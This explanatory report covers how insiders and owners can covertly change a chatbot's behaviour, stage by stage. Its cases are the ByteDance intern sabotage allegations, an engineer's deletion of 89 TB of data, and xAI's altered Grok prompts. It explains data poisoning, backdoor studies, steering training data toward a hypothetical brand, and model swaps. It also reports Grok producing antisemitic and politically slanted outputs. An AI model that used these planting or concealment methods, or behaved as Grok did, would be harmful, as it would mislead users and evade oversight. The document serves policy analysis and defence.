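# Insiders and owners who covertly change how an AI model behaves

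## Where a model's behaviour is set, and who can reach it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue and answer text. The firm that builds the model shapes its answers through many choices about data, training and instructions. The people who carry out those choices can also alter them, and some alterations are hard for users, or even colleagues, to notice.

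Three episodes have given practical importance to the questions of who inside a developer can change a model's behaviour, at what stage of its development, and who would find out. ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, accused an intern of altering code in 2024 to disrupt the training of its models, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed an "unauthorized modification" for its chatbot Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Two months later, users reported that Grok 4, a newer model, searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions.

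An *insider* is anyone whose work gives them access to a model's data, code, weights or instructions, from an intern to an executive. An *owner* is a person who controls the developer and can direct or dismiss the people who would check a change. Neither has to break in, which is the hardest part of an outside attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden triggers in AI, notes that insiders start with valid credentials and already know the systems.

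### From raw data to the screen

Few developers describe their training in full, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, did so for its Olmo 3 family of language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the models' data, code and intermediate versions, so it can serve as a guide to the stages of training. To see what each stage allows, suppose that someone at a developer wants its chatbot to praise Northwick, a fictional maker of electric bicycles.

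Work on a model begins with data collection, in which engineers gather web pages, academic papers and computer code, remove duplicates and filter out what they judge to be poor. For Olmo 3, this left a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), from which the team drew a training mix of about 6 trillion. An insider could slip in flattering pages about Northwick, or loosen a filter so that the company's press releases get through. Outsiders can also reach this stage by posting text on the public web and waiting for a crawler to collect it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models, calls this "spray and pray", because the outsider cannot tell whether the text will survive the filters. An insider who can read the filter code can predict this much better.

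In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in that mix, and the training code adjusts the model's *weights* after each batch of predictions. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as an AI organization's crown jewels. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors.

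Surprisingly little training text can change how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne cite work at the AI developer Anthropic in which 250 documents were enough to plant a *backdoor* in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The documents averaged about 1,150 tokens each. Together, they would make up roughly one token in twenty million of the training data for the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

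A general leaning with no trigger may take more data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well making up about 1% of the data. They then posed scenarios with one option that respected the developers' intentions and one that did not. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. The difference persisted through later training, which was identical for all the models. In one test condition after that training, the altered model chose badly 9% of the time and the unaltered one 34%. Documents about AI systems behaving badly had a weaker effect. They raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and after the later training that model did better than the unaltered one, though other ways of adding the bad examples did produce a lasting increase. The study did not test praise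 for a bicycle maker, but it suggests that Northwick's friend could shift a disposition with a small share of the data, and would have to wait until the end of training to learn whether the shift had lasted.

A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but has no settled manner or values until post-training supplies them. The Olmo 3 team first trained on example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the training code rewards outputs that score well. The whole process took about nine days. Northwick's friend could write a few hundred conversations in which the assistant warmly recommends a Northwick bicycle, or change the scoring so that such answers score higher. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also lists synthetic data, reinforcement-learning environments, evaluations, the training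 code and the AI-based evaluators as things that a rogue person or model could corrupt.

Most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering with it mostly requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne also think, though they offer no measurements, that developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet and underestimate the risk from their own staff. They note one way outsiders could still influence a model. If a firm trains on users' ratings, a group of users could coax out slanted answers and give them a thumbs-up.

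After training ends, the weights no longer change, but the developer can still alter the model's behaviour in several other places. One is the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that is separate from the weights and that the model reads before each conversation. A line such as "when bicycles come up, speak well of Northwick" takes minutes to add and works from the next conversation on. Such instructions can strongly influence what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, after secretly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The share who chose a sponsored title was 22.4% with ordinary search placement and 61.2% when the chatbot argued for those titles. When the researchers instructed the model to conceal its intent, participants'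 accuracy in detecting the promotion fell below 10%.

Many chatbots also query a search engine or other tools and read the results before they answer. An engineer who controls the ranking of those results could put glowing Northwick reviews at the top without changing the weights or the prompt. Tools also let a model search for material that nobody told it to consult, which is one possible reading of the Grok 4 reports. An output filter, often a second, smaller model, may block or replace the model's answer before it reaches the user. A filter could suppress criticism of Northwick, but it is a clumsy way to add praise.

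The last stage is release, when staff load a file of weights onto the firm's servers or, for *open weights*, publish it for anyone to download and run. Someone with access at this point could replace the approved file with a slanted version trained separately. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap, and recommend that developers compute a checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, for the file in use and compare it with the approved version's. This would expose a substituted file, but not a tendency to praise Northwick that was already in the weights when the firm approved them.

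Firms seldom publish their access lists, so the division of labour below is only typical. In a small company, one engineer may hold most of these permissions.

| Stage | How long a change lasts | Who can normally make it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The life of the model, and of any later model that reuses the data | Data engineers, outside suppliers; the public, indirectly |
| Pre-training | The life of the model, unless later training weakens it | Pre-training researchers, engineers who run the computing cluster |
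| Post-training | In every copy, until someone retrains the model | Post-training researchers, contractors who write or rate examples |
| System prompt | Until the next edit | Product engineers and whoever reviews their edits |
| Search and tools | Until someone changes the settings | Product and search engineers |
| Output filters | Until someone changes the rule | Safety and moderation staff |
| Release | Until the next release; indefinitely for downloaded copies | Deployment engineers, managers who sign off |

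Executives and owners may never touch any of these systems themselves. They can tell the people in the right-hand column what to do.

### A line in the prompt, or examples in the training data

Northwick's friend has two realistic options, the prompt and the post-training data, and an older experiment compared something very close to them. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, wanted a model to behave as if it had read an instruction that nobody had given it. They define the goal like this:

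M(x) = the response to x with p added, if x belongs to X_t; otherwise the response to x alone.

Here M is the model, x is the user's request, p is the absent instruction (the "virtual prompt"), and X_t is the set of requests meant to trigger it, such as all requests about a given company.

One of the researchers' targets was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They wrote an instruction to make the sentiment towards it subtly more negative where appropriate, and tested two ways of getting Alpaca, a small model of the time, to follow it. In the first, they attached the instruction to the questions they gave Alpaca. In the second, they had a stronger model write answers that followed the instruction, paired those answers with the questions alone, and included 520 such pairs among Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. Unaltered, Alpaca was negative about OpenAI in 6% of its answers to the test questions.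 This rose to 21% with the instruction attached and 72% with the altered training data. The quality of its answers to general requests barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale, but on questions about OpenAI it fell from 7.0 to 4.4, so a tester who happened to ask about OpenAI could have noticed the drop.

Alpaca was poor at following instructions, so its results don't show that training steers a model more strongly than a prompt does. The stronger model that wrote the doctored answers reached 76.5% with only the attached sentence, and current models follow instructions far better than either. The advantage of altering the training data is that the change lasts longer and is harder to detect.

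A colleague can remove the Northwick line from the system prompt by deleting it. The line also doesn't reach people who download an open-weight model, because they supply their own system prompt or use none. Praise learned in post-training, however, is part of every copy of the model. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) describes a small example that was done openly. Entrants in a contest on covert advertising trained a model to blend advertisements into its answers so smoothly that classifiers missed them, then posted the weights online, so anyone who downloads them gets the advertising habit too. Someone has to notice such a habit before a developer can remove it, either by training the model again or by going back to an earlier saved version.

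A line in a prompt is harder to hide than a change made through training, because it is a readable sentence in a file, usually with a record of who edited it, and users often manage to extract system prompts with clever questions. Yan and colleagues remark in a footnote that a developer who wanted to sway public opinion would prefer training, to avoid exposure through leaked prompts or a review of the logs. Training leaves no such sentence to find, and although the doctored examples remain in the dataset, outsiders can read the training data of very few models besides Olmo 3.

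Users may also be able to counter steering that is done through instructions. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a thirty-token request from the user removed the pull towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products. This does not show whether a similar request would cancel a preference in the weights, and there is less reason to be hopeful about that case because the user would have no particular cause to make the request.

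Changing the prompt is quicker than changing the model through training. To use training, someone has to get examples into a dataset before a run starts, wait days or weeks, and hope that nobody rebalances the data in the meantime.

### Terms, and four questions

*Sabotage* is deliberate damage to a model or its training that leaves a worse model or none at all. ByteDance alleged this kind of damage. Others use the word more loosely. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that counts noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures as "virtual sabotage". An *implanted behaviour* is a disposition that someone deliberately trained or edited into the weights. Banerjee and Aarne draw a similar line between "model sabotage" and "model subversion", in which the model itself comes to serve the attacker.

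The doctored Northwick conversations would produce an implanted behaviour, but the Northwick line in the system prompt would not, because it leaves the weights unchanged, even if the two look alike to a user. If the model only ever recited a compliment, neither would amount to a *secret loyalty*, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance someone's interests.

An *unauthorized* change lacks the approval that the firm's own rules require. A *covert* change is hidden from people entitled to know of it, and the word means little unless we say who those people are. A change is often one but not the other. If Northwick pays for its praise, and a manager approves the prompt line through the normal review but never tells the public, the change is authorized but covert towards users. If an engineer skips the review and adds the line to a file that the whole company can read, the change is unauthorized,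 though colleagues could find it the same day. When an owner orders a change, it is hard to say whether it is unauthorized, unless the firm has rules that bind the owner too.

Each case therefore has to answer the same four questions:

1. What did the change alter: the data, the training process, the weights, the prompt, a tool, a filter or the released file?
2. Who made it?
3. With whose approval?
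4. Hidden from whom?

The answer to the second question can be "nobody". A model may learn to favour Northwick from enthusiastic cycling forums in its pre-training data, without anyone at the developer intending it. From the outside, that bias could look exactly like a planted one.

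## Sabotage of training: the ByteDance intern case

Tian Keyu admits that he stopped a colleague's model training jobs several times in 2024, while he was an intern at ByteDance. The company and a group of former colleagues accuse him of much more, and a Beijing court has so far granted only a small part of what ByteDance asked for. Chinese media usually call the affair "model poisoning", which normally means feeding a model bad data to change what it learns, but Tian rejects the term. His accusers say that models were badly damaged, but they do not claim that he trained one to behave in a particular way he had chosen.

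### From the internship to the award

As an undergraduate in Beijing, Tian was first author of two papers at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. He joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021, according to *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a comparison of the rival accounts by the Chinese business outlet 字母榜. His work over the next three years included reinforcement learning and image generation. His best-known work there was VAR, a method that predicts a coarse version of a picture and then finer and finer ones, much as a language model predicts the next word.

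The team trained its models on a shared cluster of machines with GPUs, the specialised processors used for most AI training. ByteDance says that in June and July 2024 Tian wrote and altered code to disrupt model training for one of the team's research projects. The company dismissed him in August.

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had attacked ByteDance's large language model, disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. Chen, in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*, reports that ByteDance confirmed it had dismissed the intern for "maliciously interfering" with a training task but called the figures exaggerated. ByteDance made that statement on 19 October, but two days later Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*,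 still put the damage at $10 million in the headline.

According to an internal notice of 5 November, Tian acted because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance then sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on 25 November, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*. The 8 million yuan is roughly a ninth of the figure in the October headline. Lawyers cited by TechNode thought it was consistent with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

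Chinese companies often sue employees, but Mo and Goh, reporting for Reuters, noted that a suit of this size against an intern was unusual. ByteDance at first left the matter to Tian's university. According to an insider in 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company later sued because Tian kept denying the attack, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were slandering him. Tian says he never blamed anyone else, and that he went to the police, with the company's knowledge, to find out who was writing anonymous posts about the case.

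In early December, with the suit pending, the VAR paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, as Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reported. Anonymous critics responded with an open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, asking the conference to reconsider the prize and ByteDance to withdraw the paper. They accepted that the paper was technically sound, but complained that its first author had sabotaged at least two other projects over five months and had gained access to company GPUs by hacking to advance his own.

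Early coverage, including Mo and Goh's, wrongly described the target as the training infrastructure of a large language model. The October rumours had described it similarly. ByteDance described the target as a research project in its commercial technology team, and said that the attack had not affected its main large models or its online business. The two projects that former colleagues later named generate images and video. A language model appears in their allegations only as a component that one of these projects used to interpret requests.

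### The judgment, the appeal and the question of wages

The Haidian court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). It rejected ByteDance's tort claim for 8 million yuan (tort law covers wrongful harm whether or not the parties have a contract) and refused to order an apology. ByteDance appealed. The appeal was still pending on 16 October 2026, and no ruling was publicly known by early December.

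The court has not published the judgment, so its reasons are unknown. It may have rejected the tort claim because ByteDance did not prove its loss, because the contract already covered the matter, or because it did not believe ByteDance's account. The award for breach may rest only on the conduct that Tian admits, since that alone could have broken the terms of his internship. The ruling therefore does not establish whose account is true. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*, takes the finding of breach to mean that Tian's conduct was not criminal, but a civil claim for damages does not decide whether he committed a crime.

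Reports also disagree about what he has to pay. Bloomberg saw a ruling in the case and reported that the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian, who is a party to the case and was speaking from memory, says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests that the sum already includes the wages. If Tian's arithmetic is right, he earned less than 500,000 yuan in total and would owe less than a million on either account, so the difference between the two is modest compared with the original claim.

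### Three accounts of 2024

Tian did not tell his side at length until 12 October 2026, when a Chinese podcast released an interview with him. Bloomberg had just reported that investors had put nearly $30 million into his new company at a valuation of $200 million. On 13 October, a detailed statement by former members of his team began to circulate, ending with a warning to investors to check his record.

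| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About ten days, about five interventions | March to 30 July 2024 |
| Target | One research project | The jobs of one fellow intern | LlamaGen (images), then Goku (video) |
| Motive | Dissatisfaction with the sharing of resources | Anger at the intern's treatment of others | Need for GPUs, rivalry between projects |
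| Conduct | Writing and altering code to disrupt training | Stopping or stalling jobs by hand | Corrupting data, making training diverge, stalling jobs, altering weights |
| Harm | Wasted resources; 8 million yuan claimed | Some damage to that intern's experiments | Months of lost work on two projects |

According to Tian, a new intern, whom he calls A, took over computing capacity that belonged to others and shut down their programs. A picked on mild-mannered colleagues and left Tian alone. One colleague, he says, stopped submitting jobs before going home because A would only kill them. The group complained to its leader, who did nothing. Tian then had GPT write a program that could stall or stop A's jobs, to return the GPUs A had taken to the others. He now calls this "simple justice" but also immature, and concedes that A, who had administrator rights, had at least acted more openly than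 he did. He denies touching anyone else's experiments and says he apologised to everyone at a large online meeting in late July 2024.

The former colleagues say the first damage occurred in March, when LlamaGen was a small project that interns ran on at most 100 GPUs. LlamaGen used T5, a public language model, to interpret the text of each request, and the colleagues allege that Tian damaged the project's copy of T5's weights. The fault went away when they downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, but nobody found the cause.

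In April ByteDance started Goku, a video-generation project. At first it had about as many GPUs as the text-to-image version of VAR that Tian was building, but in June the company began to favour Goku. The colleagues say that Goku became the main target between May and July. Its training initially broke off every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. The machines also stopped using the same random order to divide up the training data, so nobody could reproduce a run. Then the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, spiked so often that no useful experiment was possible.

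These failures were hard to diagnose. 虎嗅's *我们不该投资更多的「田柯宇」* (2026) relays one example in which 100 machines ran the same program and only one went wrong. In the worst month or two, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts, day and night, with handover meetings each morning and evening. The colleagues say Tian himself attended troubleshooting meetings.

The search ended on 30 July, when a team member noticed altered code in the training software on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. Tian told the team leader that he had wanted to study the code. The next day another colleague found many files in Tian's personal folder that seemed designed to disrupt training, and the team spent the day matching them to failures from the previous months.

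Tian admits that he stopped A's jobs without permission, using a program written for the purpose, and that this wasted people's time. The only court finding on record is that he broke his contract. Everything else is allegation, including the damaged weights, the corrupted data, the months of failed training and the names of the two projects.

The colleagues' allegations have some support. Three people signed the statement as witnesses: Shilong Zhang and Chongjian Ge, who worked on Goku as researchers, and Ting-Che Lin, who ran its data work. 凤凰网 checked the witnesses' public profiles and found that they were consistent with the statement, and that two of the three were joint first authors of the Goku paper. A later version of the statement listed five people, including the first author of LlamaGen. In December 2024, before Tian's start-up existed, the anonymous critics had already described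 five months of attacks on two projects, so the main claims were not invented in 2026 to scare off his investors. However, the same people may have written both the 2024 account and the later statement.

ByteDance's own account is evidence against Tian's claim that the sabotage lasted ten days. In October 2024 the company was trying to calm rumours and had reason to make the damage look small, yet a few weeks later it still told staff in a notice that the sabotage had lasted two months. The evidence that it began earlier, in March, is weaker. It consists of a record that the colleagues say comes from ByteDance's internal code system, and a link they drew between an old, unexplained fault and files they found in July. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons such as faulty hardware, so once the team had a culprit, it could easily have blamed him for some failures he didn't cause.

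The accounts of whom Tian targeted may overlap more than they seem to. Goku was a team project, so stopping one member's Goku jobs would have delayed the others. If A was working on Goku, Tian could sincerely remember acting against one person even though the whole team was affected. This would not explain altered weights or corrupted data, which go well beyond stopping a job.

Tian's motive is also less puzzling than the dispute over it suggests. He insists that he never lacked GPUs, while the colleagues say his project badly needed them. But by his own account he wanted to take GPUs from A and return them to other people, which implies he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. Competition for GPUs fits the alleged attacks on Goku better than those on LlamaGen, which used too few to be worth fighting over. For LlamaGen, the colleagues' case is more plausible if the motive was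 rivalry between two image-generation projects.

### The model behind the demonstration

The 2026 statement also makes an allegation about a test version of the text-to-image VAR, which Tian shared with colleagues on an internal chat server while he was developing the model. The former colleagues claim that, in a review after his dismissal, the team discovered that the test version's pictures had come from PixArt, an image generator that anyone could already download. They add that the set-up put the word "City" in front of every request before passing it on. Testers had been puzzled to see the outlines of city buildings in the backgrounds of their pictures.

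According to the statement, Tian's manager examined the real model and found that its training was in serious trouble and its results fell far short of the test version's. The team had to redo much of the work in a new project called Infinity. 字母榜 reports that the former colleagues also conclude from this that the prize-winning VAR paper contained fabrication. That does not follow, because the paper and the internal text-to-image model were separate work, and the critics who wanted the award withdrawn in 2024 had called the paper technically sound.

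If the allegation is true, this was a model swap, and the added word worked like a very short system prompt that the testers could not see. Neither would count as an implanted behaviour, because PixArt's weights were unchanged from the published version. The city buildings appeared because of the extra word in the request and would have disappeared without it. This is the only part of the story in which the alleged deception depended on a model that worked well. Colleagues tested it every day and saw something odd in its output, but did not work out that they had the wrong model.

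### Does breaking a model show that someone could steer one?

Even if the former colleagues are right in every detail, that does not necessarily mean an intern could also have given one of ByteDance's models a behaviour of his choice, such as slipping bicycles from the fictional Northwick into an image generator's street scenes.

Tian's access supports this conclusion. According to the colleagues, he could change the training software, the order of the data and the stored weights of other people's models. Someone who wanted to plant a behaviour would change the same things, and anyone who can overwrite a file of weights with noise can also replace it with carefully altered weights. A researcher with his record would also have had the technical knowledge.

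Subtle changes to a model's behavior are also worrying because they are hard to detect. According to the colleagues' timeline, the Goku team searched for weeks for a fault that wrecked its work every day. No one would have started a search if the video generator had run smoothly but showed one make of bicycle slightly more often than others.

The case against is that an implanted behaviour has to meet conditions that damage does not. Let w be a model's original weights and w′ the weights after someone has interfered. Q is the general quality of the model's output, B is how strongly it shows the chosen behaviour, and T stands for whatever training comes later. The two aims then look like this:

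Sabotage of the weights: Q(w′) is clearly lower than Q(w).

Implanted behaviour: Q(w′) is about the same as Q(w), and B(T(w′)) is clearly higher than B(T(w)).

Almost any large, careless change to the weights will make a model worse. Training has adjusted the weights to work together, and someone can disrupt them with random noise without understanding what they do. The same noise has practically no chance of producing a preference for Northwick. For that, Tian would have needed pictures of the bicycles, some training of his own and the GPUs to run it. Unlike a saboteur, who wants poor output, he would also have had to check that the model's other pictures had not become worse. A drop in quality, like the one Yan and colleagues saw in Alpaca's answers about OpenAI, would have led his colleagues to look for a cause.

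The last condition, survival through later training, would have been especially hard to meet in a research group, because its members restart runs, change the data and throw away early versions. If Tian had planted a preference in Goku in May, it could easily have disappeared in June when someone started again from fresh weights. Some of the tendencies that Tice and colleagues trained into models did not last, so even a careful implanter could not count on success. Sabotage does not have to last, because a run that fails for a week sets the team back a week whatever happens to the model afterwards.

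Tian admits to stopping A's jobs five times. A would have lost some work and the experiments would have been delayed, but the stoppages would not have changed the model's weights or made it behave differently. Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and can normally resume a stopped job from the latest one.

The claim about weights is the accusation closest to implanting a behaviour. The anonymous critics wrote in 2024 that Tian had modified models his colleagues had already trained, so that nobody could reproduce their results, and the 2026 statement describes the damage to LlamaGen's copy of T5. In both cases the alleged effect was a worse or less reliable model. Neither document mentions a new behaviour that someone could have wanted for its own sake. Both use the word "backdoor" in the older sense of an unauthorized way to log in to a computer.

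The ByteDance case is therefore much better evidence of an insider's opportunity to tamper with a model than of the ability to change its behaviour. If the colleagues are right, a single intern could access the code and weights of other people's projects for months before anyone identified him. Experiments can test whether someone with that access could also plant a lasting behaviour, and researchers have deliberately implanted behaviours in their own models.

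### Wang and the 89 terabytes

Another Beijing case from the same summer shows how little a person needs to know about models to ruin work on them. An engineer surnamed Wang worked at a technology company, in a department that used AI to make short dramas. Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, the company told the department three times to move its files to a new group of servers, after which staff would no longer have permission to use the old one. Wang and everyone else acknowledged the message. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes what happened next.

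On the afternoon of 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his former password. He could not find his own department's folder, so he tried to list the files of the AI games department. When the system was slow to respond, he entered a command to delete everything there and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it. By then it had affected about 89 terabytes of data, including the company's models for generating and rendering 3D images and the material for training them, according to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). The department's research projects stopped.

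Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had promised to let an acquaintance secretly run models on the company's machines, and concluded that he had deleted the data to make room for the models. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. On 4 March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court dismissed his appeal on 26 June.

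Wang's punishment was far heavier than Tian's, although he has to pay less than half as much and, according to prosecutors, mainly wanted disk space. Tian, by contrast, admits that he set out to disrupt someone's training. One reason is that Wang's company went to the police, while ByteDance went to Tian's university and then to a civil court. Wang's case was also easier to prove, because a single command had deleted a known quantity of data and the company could show what it had spent on recovering the files and restarting its training. If an insider implanted a behaviour instead, the files would remain and the training would continue, so prosecutors would have no comparable loss to show.

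## Authorized and unauthorized changes: Grok's instructions in 2025

Three times in 2025, the text that xAI's model Grok receives before it answers was changed, and Grok then wrote things that the company disowned. By xAI's account, the model's weights were not changed. The episodes destroyed nothing, whereas ByteDance and Wang's employer both lost work.

People can talk to Grok privately in an app or on a website, or they can type "@grok" in a post on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns, and a bot will reply publicly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, as Gizmodo reported. In October the business was renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026).

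### February: sources to ignore

On the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, users asked the new Grok 3 who spreads the most misinformation. With the "Think" setting on, Grok shows its chain of thought, the text it produces before an answer. This text included a reference to an explicit instruction not to mention Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this once. By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

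VentureBeat reported that a user who posts as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the instruction for Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction did not work very well. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok replied that it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, but still called Musk "a notable contender". It also recited the instruction when asked.

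Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change on X. According to Fortune (2025), he said an employee had changed the prompt, thinking it would help, without checking with anyone at the company. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Windows Central quotes him as saying that Musk was not involved at any point, that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should". Euronews checked the reversal and found that Grok now answered the question about disinformation with Musk's name.

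Babuschkin seems to have meant by "the system" that users could get Grok to recite its system prompt and complain about what they found. He wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", in a post that he or xAI later deleted. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. But The Decoder (2025) noted that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a precaution against the text appearing in answers by accident.

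### May: South Africa in unrelated replies

On 14 May the @grok bot began mentioning South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects. The Verge's *Grok’s white genocide fixation caused by ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025) describes how Grok replied to a video of a cat drinking water by discussing the deaths of white farmers. Another reply connected a question about the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants with "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song. Grok answered a question about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary by writing that the claim of "white genocide" was "highly debated", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

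xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, Platformer adds, and then posted a statement late on Thursday, which VentureBeat reprinted. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. It "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had circumvented the company's existing review of prompt changes. The statement did not quote the instruction or say who wrote it.

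The new instruction would have been in Grok's prompt even when a user asked about baseball. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to such instructions, especially ones that conflict with other instructions. He said that if the prompt was the cause, xAI had released the change without enough testing.

### July: two sets of instructions

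On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Gizmodo describes the update as an attempt to correct the "center-left bias" that Musk had complained of. At 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, xAI added several lines to the prompts it had been publishing since May, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. In one line, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and that it need not repeat this to the user. By Tuesday morning, users were accusing Grok of a tilt to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

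That same Tuesday, 8 July, the bot on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* reports that the bot also posted graphic sexual threats against a user.

xAI's explanation changed over a few days. On the Tuesday, the company said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts and mentioned updating the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on Friday, xAI apologised and published a detailed account, which the web page *Groks instructies* preserves in full.

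According to this account, xAI updated some code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update unexpectedly added old instructions, which the company had stopped using, to the end of what the bot read. The underlying language model had not changed. Engineers looked for the cause by running ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see whether the bad replies went away. They blamed three lines: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Together, these lines made Grok adopt whatever leanings it found in a thread, including hatred. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, about 16 hours after the update.

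Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. Anyone who read those prompts on 8 July would therefore have seen only some of the instructions Grok was following, although the published instructions and the ones in use had much in common.

| | Lines xAI published on 6 July | Old lines that returned on 7 July, according to xAI |
|---|---|---|
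| Giving offence | Do not shy away from politically incorrect claims, if well substantiated | Not afraid to offend people who are politically correct |
| The media | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media |
| The user's tone | Nothing reported | Reflect the tone of the post; reply like a human and be engaging |

xAI blamed the old lines, which made the outburst an accident. If the published lines contributed, then part of the cause was something the company had deliberately asked for two days earlier.

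The timing gives xAI's account some support. The old lines returned about 31 hours after the new ones were published, and according to Engadget the trouble peaked only after that, on 8 July. The Verge later wrote of a "multi-day series of tirades", which is hard to reconcile with 16 hours unless it means that the posts ran from Monday night into Tuesday. xAI's next steps also support its account a little. It removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the outburst, but The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt of Grok 4, which xAI released that week. When Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, then gave its surname as "Hitler", xAI traced the answer to a web search that had turned up headlines about the earlier scandal. But Grok 4 was a different model, and xAI said it was now blocking hate speech before it appeared on X, so this is only weak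 evidence that the permission was harmless.

The instruction to mirror the user's tone explains Grok's hateful replies in hateful threads well, but it explains the unprompted Nazi references less well. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably also contributed. That is compatible with xAI's account, because a prompt can only bring out what a model is already able to write.

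### What became of the promises

In its May statement xAI made three promises:

1. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change.
2. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

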